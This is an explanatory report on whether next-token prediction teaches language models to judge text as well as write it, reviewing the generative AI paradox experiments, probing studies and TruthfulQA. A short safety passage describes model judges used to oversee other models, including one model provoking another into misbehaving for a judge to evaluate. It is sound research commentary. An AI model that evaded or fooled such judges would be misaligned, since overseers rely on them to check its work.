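# Next-token prediction and the generative AI paradox: does training a model to write teach it to judge?

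## What does next-token training reward, and what counts as a verdict?

Next-token prediction is the training method behind nearly all large language models, the systems that run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. At every point in an enormous collection of text, training adjusts the model to give a higher probability to whatever comes next. The resulting models write fluently and often correctly. Researchers disagree about whether this training also teaches a model to judge writing, meaning to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. One argument holds that it should not, because the training text isn't labeled right or wrong. *The Generative AI Paradox* (West et al., 2023) makes a related claim, known as the generative AI paradox hypothesis, that a model's ability to produce expert-like text can exceed its understanding of such text.

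### The loss

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "DEEPSEEK", which a model may receive as D/EEP/SEE/K. Partly for this reason, models have had trouble with spelling. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in the word instead of one. Given a run of tokens, a model outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To write, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

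Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, and it consists of next-token prediction on a very large body of text, the corpus. A model that has gone through pretraining and nothing more is a base model. The quantity that pretraining tries to make small is the cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[-\log \hat{p}(x)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\Big[-\sum_{t} \log \hat{p}(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big]$$

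Here *x* is a text from the corpus, *x<sub>t</sub>* is its *t*-th token, *p* is the distribution of texts in the corpus and *p̂* is the model's distribution. The formula looks worse than it is. At each token, the loss grows by the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 1 costs nothing, 0.5 costs 0.69, and 0.01 costs 4.6. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.)

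Suppose that 70% of the documents containing the opening "The capital of Australia is" continue it with "Canberra", which is right, and 30% with "Sydney", a common mistake, and that nothing earlier in the documents helps to predict which comes next. If the model gives "Canberra" a probability of *q* and "Sydney" the rest, the average loss at this point is −0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*). The loss is lowest at *q* = 0.7, at about 0.61 nats. A model that gave "Canberra" 0.99 would be closer to the truth, but its loss would be about 1.39 nats, more than twice as high. Further training would push it back toward 0.7.

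No term in the loss marks "Sydney" as false. The loss reflects only how often "Sydney" appears, so if the proportions in the corpus were reversed, the best achievable model would favor "Sydney". Kalai and colleagues write that the optimal base model is the one that matches the training distribution. They add that large corpora contain many factual errors, which base models may copy.

But the corpus also contains verdicts. In some quizzes, forum threads and lists of common misconceptions, the question "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?" comes just before the word "No", and there the loss falls when the model gives "No" a higher probability. Pretraining rewards correct verdicts because they appear in the corpus, which is also why it rewards "Canberra".

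These two lessons need not agree. Suppose 60% of documents in a corpus continue the sentence about the capital with "Sydney", while 90% of pages that pose the question answer "No". This is plausible, since people who pose the question usually know the answer. The loss is lowest when the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.6 in the first context and "No" a probability of 0.9 in the second. Such a model would usually write the falsehood and usually reject it when asked. One could as easily invent a corpus that produces a model that writes the truth and then denies it. Nothing in the loss ties the two contexts together, so any tie has to come from elsewhere, such as from the use of a single network for both.

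### Post-training

Most people only use models that have been through post-training, which turns a predictor of documents into something that answers questions and follows instructions. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a typical current sequence. After pretraining, the model goes through a stage called midtraining and an extension to longer documents, and then post-training begins. Supervised fine-tuning is more next-token prediction, this time on example answers that the developers selected. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers, one marked as better. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

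Post-training recipes vary. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares six base models with their post-trained versions. The developers of one of these models, Apertus 1.5, ran reinforcement learning before preference tuning. The paper also includes a version of OLMo 3 that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

Post-training complicates the question because its preference pairs and scores label some texts as better than others, a signal that pretraining lacks. A chatbot's strength or weakness as a judge may therefore come largely from post-training. Only base models give a clean test of next-token prediction, but many of the best-known experiments used chatbots.

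### Four ways to get a verdict

The simplest way to find out how a model judges a text is to ask it. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, showed models the sentence "Every child has studied" and asked whether it was a good sentence of English, yes or no. To give a stated verdict like this, a model has to process the question, have the relevant information and report it in the form requested. A wrong answer alone doesn't show whether the model lacked the information or failed to report it. The model also needs a sensible cut-off between "yes" and "no", since one biased toward "yes" will approve bad sentences along with good ones.

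Researchers often record the probability a model assigns to the word "Yes" or "True" instead of its written answer. This gives a graded score, but it still involves asking the model for a verdict. The method fails with models that reason in writing before they answer. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined 279 responses from one such judge model and found that the probability of the verdict it gave never fell below 0.99998, so the probabilities didn't show how close the decisions had been.

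Choosing among candidates is less demanding. Hu and Levy also presented "Every child has studied" together with "Every child have studied" and asked which was better, 1 or 2. The model needs no cut-off here and can succeed just by detecting what is wrong with the other option. Every model that did better than chance scored higher on these pairs than on single sentences. However, the result depends on which wrong options are offered. West and colleagues, who call this kind of test selective evaluation, distinguish easy wrong candidates from hard negatives, which are wrong in subtle ways. The order of the options can also matter, so Hu and Levy averaged over both orders.

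An observer can also get a verdict without asking the model a question, by computing the probability the model assigns to each text and choosing the higher one. In the 70/30 example, the verdict is "Canberra", by 0.7 to 0.3. Kalai and colleagues apply this method to single texts, counting a text as valid when its probability exceeds a fixed threshold. The method relies only on what a model learned in pretraining, so it suits base models, which may handle direct questions poorly. But a text can be probable for reasons unrelated to its correctness. Short texts tend to get higher probabilities than long ones, as do common words compared with rare ones. Outsiders also need access to the probabilities, which companies often withhold. Two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, OpenAI stopped providing probabilities for arbitrary tokens from one of its models.

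The fourth method examines the model's activations, the long lists of numbers its layers compute as it processes a text, and ignores its output. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of these numbers to estimate whether the text is correct. For this to work, the model only has to encode something that correlates with correctness, even if it never uses that information. The observer has to do more, because fitting the weights requires answers already labeled right or wrong. The fitted probe may also be tracking some other difference between the right and wrong answers. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) repeats a long-standing warning that an accurate probe may not be detecting the property it is named for.

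How far apart can these methods be on the same model? Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, scored the same answers by the probability of writing them, by the probability of "True" when asked, and by a linear probe. One of their questions was which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine of the same name. These are the scores from Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model:

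| Candidate answer | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" when asked | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Right–wrong pairs in the correct order | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

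The model is most likely to write that the bus is a BMW. When asked to judge the six candidate answers, it accepts four with a probability above 0.9, and two of those four are wrong. The probe scores every right answer above every wrong one, but its top score is 0.465, so a yes-or-no classifier with a cut-off of 0.5 would reject all six.

Over about 1,700 questions and three models, the probe's average score on this ranking measure was 40% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best alternative. The margin ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In every setting, asking the model worked better than using its probability of writing the answer. Hu and Levy, using models from 2022 or earlier, had found nearly the opposite for grammar and word choice, where comparing probabilities almost always worked best. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024)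 gives one likely reason for the older result. Answering a question about a sentence is a task in itself, and a weak model can fail at it even when it has the grammar right.

The newer test was also designed in a way that meant a verdict based on the probability of writing an answer could hardly do well. Gekhman and colleagues drew the wrong answers from the model's own output, so the model gave them some real probability. For 64% of the questions, they had to add the reference answer by hand because 1,000 samples had not produced it. Two papers can therefore reach opposite conclusions about how well the same model judges, and both can be right, if one asked the model for its verdict and the other measured the probability of its writing each answer.

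### Why it matters whether judging is easier

Much of the interest in this question comes from AI safety. As models take on work that people lack the time or skill to check, developers plan to have other models help check it. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) described an early plan in which trained AI agents help a person evaluate the next, more capable agent. They stated their assumption that for many tasks "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". They made an exception for yes-or-no questions, which is awkward for this report. Checking a bare "no" more or less requires working out the answer, though they argued that the assumption holds again if the answer comes with an explanation.

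Jan Leike made the case at greater length in a 2022 essay about OpenAI's plans, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. Most computer scientists believe that a large class of problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. Shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build. A paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and 12 to review, yet separate committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. (Some of that agreement could be chance. If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would agree about 62% of the time.) Leike also gives counterexamples. Writing your own signature is easier than authenticating one, and if code can't be run safely because it might hide a dangerous flaw, rewriting it could be easier than finding the flaw.

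Companies already use models as judges, although the debate is unresolved. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that an automated reviewer checks every proposed code change at OpenAI, and that by October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 outside changes a day. At Anthropic, according to *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026), one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving, and a separate judge model evaluates the resulting record. Models have also begun to write the standards for judging. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points to test suites, answer keys and scoring rubrics that one model writes and that are then used to define "correct" when training others.

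OpenAI's reviewer and the system that writes much of the code are the same underlying model, set to different tasks. Trębacz and colleagues expect the two to improve in parallel, and they watch for signs that the reviewer is losing its advantage. So far the reviewer has held up fairly well. Authors changed their code in response to 46% of its comments on entirely machine-written changes, against 53% for human-written ones. But OpenAI trained it specifically to review, so its record is weak evidence of what next-token prediction teaches. Similarly, the examples of phones, conference papers and hard computational problems show that checking can take less work than producing, for a checker who already knows how. They don't show whether a model learns that skill from training to predict what people wrote.

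## Why might training on text leave out the ability to judge it?

The pretraining loss depends on how often "Canberra" comes next, and not on whether it is the right answer. From that fact one can build an argument in four steps:

1. Pretraining scores a model only on the probability it gives to the text that comes next.
2. That score contains no label for correctness.
3. Models get good at what their training rewards.
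4. So a pretrained model should get better at producing answers than at judging them.

Steps 1 and 2 are true, as the formula shows. But they have also led researchers to a different conclusion, that the missing label makes what models write less truthful. *Truthful AI* (2021) made what it called a speculative argument that language modeling trains systems to imitate what people would write, so they will repeat answers that are plausible to people but false. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested models of the time on 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a misconception. The best model answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful.

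If nothing labels verdicts as correct, nothing labels the model's own answers as correct either, so the missing label can't explain why a model would judge worse than it answers. The argument needs some other difference between the two. A plausible one is that people mostly write about things they know something about, so a model that copies them learns a lot of correct text. It learns correct verdicts this way only where people wrote verdicts down, and most text just states things. The conclusion therefore rests on two empirical assumptions, that the corpus contains little judging and that skill at writing doesn't carry over to judging.

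### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The descriptive reading of the argument is only that the pretraining objective has no correctness label. The comparative reading is that models are worse at judging text than at producing it. The causal reading is that the objective causes this gap. Someone can accept the descriptive reading and reject the other two. The comparative reading could also be true for reasons unrelated to the objective, such as badly worded test questions.

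Even the descriptive reading covers only pretraining, because fine-tuning on human feedback rewards things other than predicting the next token, including truthfulness. *Are language models rational?* (2024) makes this point against a similar argument, that language models can't have beliefs because they only assign probabilities to tokens.

*The Generative AI Paradox* supports a comparative claim with experiments, then suggests causes for others to investigate. One suggestion, close to the causal reading, is that the training objective explicitly encourages a model to reproduce its training text, and encourages understanding "only implicitly", where it helps the model do so.

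West and colleagues also suggest causes beyond next-token prediction. A language model imitates text by many authors rather than any one person, so it may favor a document's style and overall shape over the details needed to answer questions about it. Models have also seen far more text than a person could read. An average reader would need over 32 years just to get through Wikipedia. A model can therefore often reuse a solution it has already seen where a person would have to work one out. If that is the explanation, the amount of data matters as much as the loss. The last suggestion is economic pressure. People find generation harder, so it is worth more to them, and developers may choose designs that favor it. In that case the comparative reading would still hold, but the cause would have nothing to do with next-token prediction.

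### Reading abilities off an objective

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) turned this style of reasoning into a method. (Autoregression is another name for next-token prediction.) Knowing what problem shaped an animal helps to predict what it will be good at. For example, Clark's nutcracker buries thousands of seeds a year and has to find them again, and it does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, a relative that relies less on buried seeds. Language models are trained to predict internet text, so McCoy and colleagues expected them to do better on common tasks than on rare ones, and better when the right answer is a probable piece of text. They expected the probability of the input to have a weaker effect, and they expected all three effects even on tasks where probability ought to be irrelevant.

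Ciphers are such a task. In a shift cipher, every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is common online because people use it to hide spoilers. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, decoded 51% of shift-13 messages when the hidden sentence was probable and 13% when it was improbable. A shift of 12 is over 100 times rarer. When given a shift-12 message that decodes to "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

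Bayes' rule explains why this happens. Finding the most probable output for an input is the same as finding the output that maximizes

$$P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \times P(\text{output}).$$

A coded message has only one correct decoding, so the left-hand factor should be enough to determine the answer. But a model that has learned the cipher imperfectly is left with several candidates, and its choice among them then depends partly on the right-hand factor, how likely the sentence is in general. McCoy and colleagues conclude that some tasks are harder for models than others, not that models are incapable of tasks like this one. Their analysis didn't cover post-training.

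A year later, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. (Developers post-train reasoning models, mostly by reinforcement learning on final answers, to write out long reasoning before answering.) On the cipher, o1's accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. But the difference in accuracy between common and rare tasks had shrunk a great deal. For example, o1 sorted words into reverse alphabetical order about as well as into alphabetical order, until the testers chose words that all began with *i*. They concluded that a complete analysis has to consider every kind of optimization a system has gone through.

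The method predicts that models should be better at rejecting a myth that many pages debunk than at rejecting an error nobody has written about. They should also find it harder to reach a correct verdict that is improbable in context, such as "this is wrong" after a fluent, confident proof. But the method doesn't clearly predict that models will be worse at judging text than at producing it. When McCoy and colleagues compare common tasks with rare ones, they hold difficulty constant; for example, a shift of 2 is no more complicated than a shift of 13. Writing a proof and checking one differ in difficulty as well as in frequency. Models might be better at checking even if it is rarer in the corpus, because it is easier.

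### How much judging does the corpus contain?

How much a model can learn from the verdicts in its corpus depends partly on how common they are. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, used a model to search 200,000 documents from two mathematical pretraining collections. The behaviors they searched for included verification, where the writer checks a result, and backtracking, where the writer abandons a failed approach. Both were infrequent. This isn't surprising, since people tend to publish the finished solution without the false starts.

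The amount of checking in the training text matters in practice. Gandhi and colleagues compared two small base models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. (With 25, 30, 3 and 4, one reaches 32 by (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.) Qwen-2.5-3B already checked its work and backtracked much more often than Llama-3.2-3B. After identical reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%. When the researchers first gave Llama more pretraining on mathematical text chosen to be rich in such behavior, it improved as much as Qwen had. However, they counted how often a model checks its work, not how often its checks are right. Llama benefited as much from worked examples that reached wrong answers as from ones that reached correct answers, so long as the examples showed habits such as checking and backtracking.

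*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), from the company Essential AI, comes closer to measuring the skill itself. The researchers took correct solutions, planted small errors that led to a wrong answer, added the word "Wait," and let a model continue. They tested 40 snapshots of OLMo-2, an open model, saved during pretraining, on six sets of tasks. In 231 of the 240 combinations of snapshot and task set, the model recovered from a planted error at least once. Recovery became more common as pretraining went on, with an average correlation of 0.76 between accuracy and the logarithm of the computing power used. The model recovered from an error of its own at least once in 154 of the 240 combinations.

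This is evidence that pretraining alone teaches some error detection, but the test is generous. It requires only one recovery in a set of hundreds or thousands of problems, and the word "Wait" is itself a hint that something has gone wrong. The study also counts any correct final answer as a recovery, so a model could ignore the faulty reasoning, solve the problem from scratch and get credit for spotting the error. The test of the models' own errors is harsh in one respect, because it uses only questions that every snapshot of the same size had failed.

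Base models rarely check their own work without a hint. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) found spontaneous reflection in only about 0.6% of a pretrained model's attempts at a set of math problems, although the model's activations differed between reflective and unreflective contexts. So a base model may have some ability to judge its work but seldom use it, as we would expect if it learned from text whose writers had already removed their mistakes.

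### The loss can take sides without labels

A loss with no correctness label also need not be neutral between right and wrong answers. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on 5,000 math problems, each paired once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Each model's score was the probability it gave to the correct solution, as a percentage of the total it gave to that solution and every wrong one that the program generating the errors could have produced.

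A model that merely copied the frequencies in its corpus would score 50%. When the errors were random, the largest model in this experiment, with 86 million parameters, scored 59%. Smaller ones showed no preference for the correct solution. When the wrong solutions consistently followed a false rule, the score stayed between 43.5% and 48.8% at every size. (The shortfall below 50% arose mainly because the false solutions were slightly shorter.)

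Summing over all possible errors makes a big difference. The same 86-million-parameter model preferred the correct solution to the one wrong solution in its corpus 87% of the time. Much of that apparent preference arises because the model spreads its probability for errors over many wrong answers, leaving little for any one of them.

So the loss gave correct answers a modest advantage over scattered errors and, in the main experiments, none over systematic ones. The models did favor the truth over one false rule, with the correct solution scoring about 56%, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this. These models are tiny by current standards, and arithmetic is unusually orderly. Still, the experiments show that a model can prefer correct answers without being given labels for correctness, and that this preference can disappear when people make consistent errors, as they do with many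 popular myths.

### Does predicting well require judging well?

Even if models get good at what training rewards, training may reward some abilities indirectly. Natural selection favored nutcrackers only for surviving and reproducing, yet these birds evolved good memories. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) use the term "Redescription Fallacy" for inferring that a system lacks an ability because its workings can be described in simpler terms. By that logic, a piano couldn't produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings. They argue that the training objective often can't settle whether a model has an ability, and that people have to look at what trained models do and how they do it. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a similar point about brains, which at one level also predict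 the next piece of sensory data.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave a well-known argument that prediction rewards much more than fluency. He made it in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, the day after GPT-4's launch, according to NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023). His example was a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and announces that the name of the criminal is... Predicting the next word well requires understanding the clues. In the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he describes text as "a projection of the world" and says that better prediction means learning more about the process that produced it. In a talk that Stanford eCorner (2023) published, he called prediction "the way you operationalize understanding".

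Sutskever also gave a real example, a network that OpenAI had trained some years earlier to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. The researchers found that one of its neurons tracked whether a review was favorable, although they hadn't trained it to do that. Sentiment isn't correctness, but the network had learned to judge something about a text because doing so helped with prediction.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, went further in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), arguing that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. For example, a web page might list products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Whoever wrote the entry "8633, 89, 97" could pick two primes and multiply them, but a model reading from left to right has to factor 8,633 to predict 89. Similarly, to predict which mistake a person will make, it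 helps to know both the right answer and how that person tends to miss it. A model could imitate those mistakes without being prone to them itself, as an actress can when playing a part.

These examples are good evidence that next-token prediction can reward judgment. An ideal predictor would name the murderer whenever the clues determined who it was. If a page showed a student's solution followed by a teacher's mark, an ideal predictor would have to evaluate the solution. But it would then predict the mark this teacher would give, which would often be wrong if the teacher were careless. So even an ideal predictor might be able to tell a correct solution from an incorrect one and still state a false verdict, because the false verdict is what comes next in the text.

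Real models may not learn everything that would lower their loss. One commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* replied to Yudkowsky that what a loss function rewards a system for doing "tells you very little about what the system will do". Another saw no reason to think that current designs can ever predict that well, given realistic limits on their size and data. Yudkowsky answered that he had been rebutting a narrower claim, that a system trained to imitate human text can't become smarter than the text. His examples do rebut that claim, but they don't show how much judgment any particular model has acquired.

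Part of the problem is that solving the mystery reduces the training loss very little. Suppose the detective novel is 100,000 tokens long and has eight suspects. A model with no idea who did it gives each name a probability of 1/8, so its loss is 2.08 nats when the culprit's name appears. A model that has solved the case has almost no loss there, an improvement of about 2 nats, once per book. Predicting every token a thousandth of a nat better would reduce the loss by 100 nats. Training pushes toward both, but the small general improvements probably account for far more of what a model learns, at least until they run out.

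A model also does not always learn what its objective calls for. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) found that a next-token predictor trained on many samples from a distribution can still fail on that distribution, and it attributes the failure to the training method, not the network's architecture. Sutskever was also cautious about real models, telling Huang that pretraining doesn't specify the behavior developers want, that a truthful assistant needs additional training, and that unreliability was the biggest obstacle to making the models useful. In a later interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever*, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

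### What each reading predicts

The descriptive reading gives almost no basis for predicting how well a trained model will judge. It does imply that when people are consistently wrong about something, a model won't stop repeating the error just because it predicts text more accurately. This fits both the TruthfulQA results and the systematic errors Krestnikov describes.

The comparative reading predicts that a model will do worse at judging answers to a set of questions than at answering them. Raw accuracy on the two tasks can't be compared directly, because guessing earns 50% on yes-or-no verdicts and close to nothing when the task is to name a capital. The result also depends on the standard of comparison. West and colleagues compare the model with people who write equally well, so a model could judge better than it writes and still fall short by their standard. The lag should also appear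 when judgments are measured with probabilities or a linear probe instead of stated verdicts.

The causal reading makes the most demanding predictions. The gap should already be present in base models, since pretraining couldn't have caused a gap that appeared only after post-training. Training on answers labeled right or wrong should narrow it. If Sutskever is right, it should also narrow as base models get better at prediction, even without labels. Changing the corpus while keeping the same loss would be especially informative. If adding more written verdicts closed the gap, the shortage of verdicts in the text was responsible, and next-token prediction could teach judgment from a different corpus.

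## What does the generative AI paradox hypothesis say, and what did its first tests show?

People usually have to understand a kind of work before they can do it at an expert level. *The Generative AI Paradox: "What It Can Create, It May Not Understand"* proposes that generative models are different because they acquire an ability to produce expert-like output that doesn't depend on understanding such output, and so can exceed their understanding.

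### A comparison with people

The first version of *The Generative AI Paradox* states the hypothesis as a formula:

$$g(\text{human}, t) = g(\text{model}, t) \implies u(\text{human}, t) - u(\text{model}, t) > \epsilon$$

Here *t* is a task, such as summarizing a news article. The function *g* scores production on that task, such as the share of summaries that readers accept. The function *u* scores understanding, such as the share of articles for which a person or model picks the right summary out of four. The double arrow means "if this, then that", and ε (epsilon) is a margin that keeps trivial differences from counting. The formula means that a person who produces as well as the model will understand better than the model, by more than ε. West and colleagues want ε to be "reasonably large" but never give it a value, so there is no fixed threshold for deciding whether a task supports the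 hypothesis.

The formula doesn't compare a model's understanding with its own production. Suppose a model and a group of people both write acceptable summaries 80% of the time, but the model picks the right summary 88% of the time and the people 98%. If ε is five points, the hypothesis holds, even though the model judges better than it writes. If the model instead picks correctly 70% of the time and the people 72%, the model judges worse than it writes, as the comparative reading predicts, but the hypothesis fails because the gap between the model and the people is smaller than ε.

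The formula also leaves out half of the hypothesis, because average scores can't show whether production depends on understanding. A model might write good summaries only of the articles it understands and still trail people on average. To test for dependence, researchers would have to count, question by question, how often a model produces a good answer where its understanding fails.

Few people write exactly as well as a given model, so West and colleagues relax the condition that the two be equal. They count a task as support when models match or beat people at production and trail them at understanding. They reason that people who could write as well as the model would presumably understand even better than the people in the experiment did, which is plausible but was not measured.

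Understanding can't be observed directly, so the experiments measure two of its effects. In selective evaluation, a model chooses among candidate responses, and in interrogative evaluation, it answers questions about model-generated text.

### Thirteen language tasks

West and colleagues tested two OpenAI chatbots, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, between July and September 2023. They used 500 examples from each of 13 datasets and included no worked examples in the prompt. The datasets cover common sense (five), dialogue (three), reading comprehension (two), inference from one statement to another (two), and news summarization (one, XSUM).

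Each task came in a production form, where the model answered freely, and a selective form, where it chose from given answers. In one item, Austin had a rough day at work, went to a bar and had a drink, and the model had to say why Austin did this. In the production form, it wrote that Austin probably wanted to relax, unwind or escape from the day's stress. In the selective form, the choices were "Settle down", "Go to the bar" and "Order a drink". The model chose "Go to the bar", although the reference answer, "Settle down", was close to what it had just written.

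Workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, judged whether the free-form answers were acceptable and took the multiple-choice tests themselves. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one of the two models beat people at producing answers but trailed them at choosing the correct one. Both models did so on 7 of those 10.

The two abilities were also more closely linked in people than in GPT-4. Across the tasks, people's accuracy at choosing rose more steeply with their production scores. This comparison rests on only 13 data points, and for two of them the researchers used a deliberately harder version of the choice test.

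### The fall from 100% to 19%

The hardened tests were for XSUM and FaithDial, a dialogue dataset in which every reply has to stick to the facts in a given passage. Unlike the other eleven datasets, these two didn't come with wrong options, so West and colleagues could build their own and vary the difficulty. For an easy wrong option, they used the right answer to a different item. For example, a reader choosing a reply to a question about surfing away from the ocean could easily rule out "do you know who the first person to climb it was?"

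To make a hard negative, the researchers replaced up to two names or other specific details in the source passage with others of the same type from the same document, then had GPT-4 write an answer based on the altered passage. The answer was fluent and on topic but had one or two details wrong.

On XSUM, GPT-4 chose the right summary 100% of the time when the wrong options were easy to rule out and 19% of the time when they were hard to rule out. People stayed accurate at both levels. GPT-4's accuracy dropped much less on FaithDial. West and colleagues found that models made the most mistakes when the answers were long and difficult, such as summaries of long documents.

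Each item had one right option and three wrong ones, so guessing would score about 25%. GPT-4 scored 19% on 500 items, about three standard errors lower, which is unlikely to be bad luck. A model that couldn't spot the errors would have scored near 25%, so something must have drawn GPT-4 toward the wrong summaries.

One possible explanation is that GPT-4 favors its own style. People wrote the right summaries and GPT-4 wrote the wrong ones, so this preference would tend to make it pick the wrong ones whatever the facts. Having GPT-4 rewrite the correct summaries as well would have separated this explanation from poor understanding, but the study reports no such control. The 19% figure is good evidence that GPT-4 could be badly misled as a judge, but weaker evidence of how much it understood.

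### Asking a model about its own text

For the interrogative tests, West and colleagues reversed three of the tasks. They gave the model an XSUM summary, had it write a matching article, and then asked it to pick the best summary of that article from the usual options. For Mutual+, a dialogue dataset, the model wrote a conversation leading up to a given line and then picked the best next line. For HellaSwag, a commonsense dataset, it wrote the events before a given sentence and then chose the sentence that followed best. Workers checked the generated texts, and the model answered questions only about the correct ones.

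Both models made frequent errors about text they had just written. People who answered the same questions about the same text did better every time, even though they hadn't written it. The articles and conversations were new, so they couldn't have been in the models' training data, which is a clear advantage of this test over the selective tests.

The study also includes a small set of stories by GPT-4 with questions written by hand. In one story, three friends build a house "after years of saving money and sketching designs", and then Bob the architect sketches a two-storied country house. When asked how many times Bob sketched the house, GPT-4 answered that the story mentions it once. West and colleagues marked this wrong, reasoning that Bob must have sketched many designs over the years. But the story attributes the years of sketching to all three friends, and it mentions only one sketch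 by Bob. They also marked GPT-4 wrong for answering that the plumbing came after the walls, because builders normally install plumbing first.

Other examples are harder to excuse. In one, GPT-4 contradicted itself about a story in which people find buried treasure and report it to the town authorities. It answered that a reader would expect them to report it, and then, to a later question, that reporting it was the most surprising part of the story. The researchers looked for simple questions that the model got wrong, so these examples show the kinds of errors it makes but can't be used to estimate how common those errors are.

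In one experiment, though, GPT-4 was often better at judging texts than at writing them. The experiment used COLLIE, a set of writing exercises with exact constraints, such as a sentence of 10 words in which the third is "soft", the seventh "beach" and the tenth "math". West and colleagues had GPT-4 write 50 texts for each of 13 kinds of constraint and then asked it whether each text met the constraint. Their explanation is that a precise constraint is easy to check but hard to satisfy. The result counts against the simpler claim that models produce better than they judge, but not against the formula, because people find such checks trivial and may still have beaten GPT-4 at them.

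### Did people really write worse?

Workers also compared human answers side by side with answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and they often preferred the model's answer, usually because it was longer, more elegant or more informative. Those who chose the human answer tended to like its brevity.

The human answers, however, were the reference answers that came with the datasets. In the Austin example, the worker saw GPT-4's full sentence about unwinding after a hard day next to the two words "Settle down". Whoever wrote "Settle down" was filling in an option for a multiple-choice test, not trying to give the best explanation. Eleven of the 13 datasets were originally multiple-choice tests.

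This also affects the main result, because the human production score came from the reference answers too. West and colleagues had workers rate those answers, and used the share rated correct as the score, rather than having people write new ones. People trying to answer the questions in full might have done better, and then fewer of the 10 datasets would have fitted the pattern.

It also means that *g*(human) and *u*(human) describe different people. The first is the score of whoever wrote the datasets, and the second is the score of workers from a pool of 130, whom the researchers selected as the best performers in a paid qualifying round. The formula requires both scores to come from the same person, but nobody in the experiment had both.

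Majority voting also helped the human score for choosing, since three workers answered each question and the majority answer counted. If each worker is right 85% of the time and they make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 94% of the time. The models had no such vote, and their sampling setting left some randomness in their choices. Voting may therefore explain part of the gap between people and models, but it can't account for the gap on XSUM, which is far too large.

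The tests of production and choice also used different standards. A free answer passed if workers found it acceptable, but a choice passed only if it matched the reference answer. Workers must have rejected some reference answers, since the models' answers scored higher than the references on most datasets, yet the choice test still treated those references as correct. People's choices were scored against the same references, so this doesn't obviously favor them, but it makes the production and choice scores hard to compare.

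For the interrogative tests, the hypothesis predicts that people can answer simple questions about their own writing and that models can't. West and colleagues tested people on the models' writing instead. They assumed people would answer nearly perfectly about their own, and skipped collecting it, which they call a complex process. Most writers could probably pass such a test, but the claim is specifically about people who write as well as GPT-4, and the study didn't test any.

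Even if the reported gap is accurate, it can't be attributed to next-token prediction, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also been through post-training. Post-training often rewards answers that people like, which might by itself explain why workers preferred long and elegant ones.

### A painter and a critic

A more basic problem with the image experiments is that one model made the pictures and other models judged them. The pictures came from Midjourney, a commercial program that generates images from written descriptions. The selective tests used CLIP and OpenCLIP, which score how well a picture fits a caption. The interrogative tests used BLIP-2, a research model that answers questions about pictures, and two chatbots, Microsoft's BingChat and Google's Bard. West and colleagues chose separate judges because image generators were even worse at understanding.

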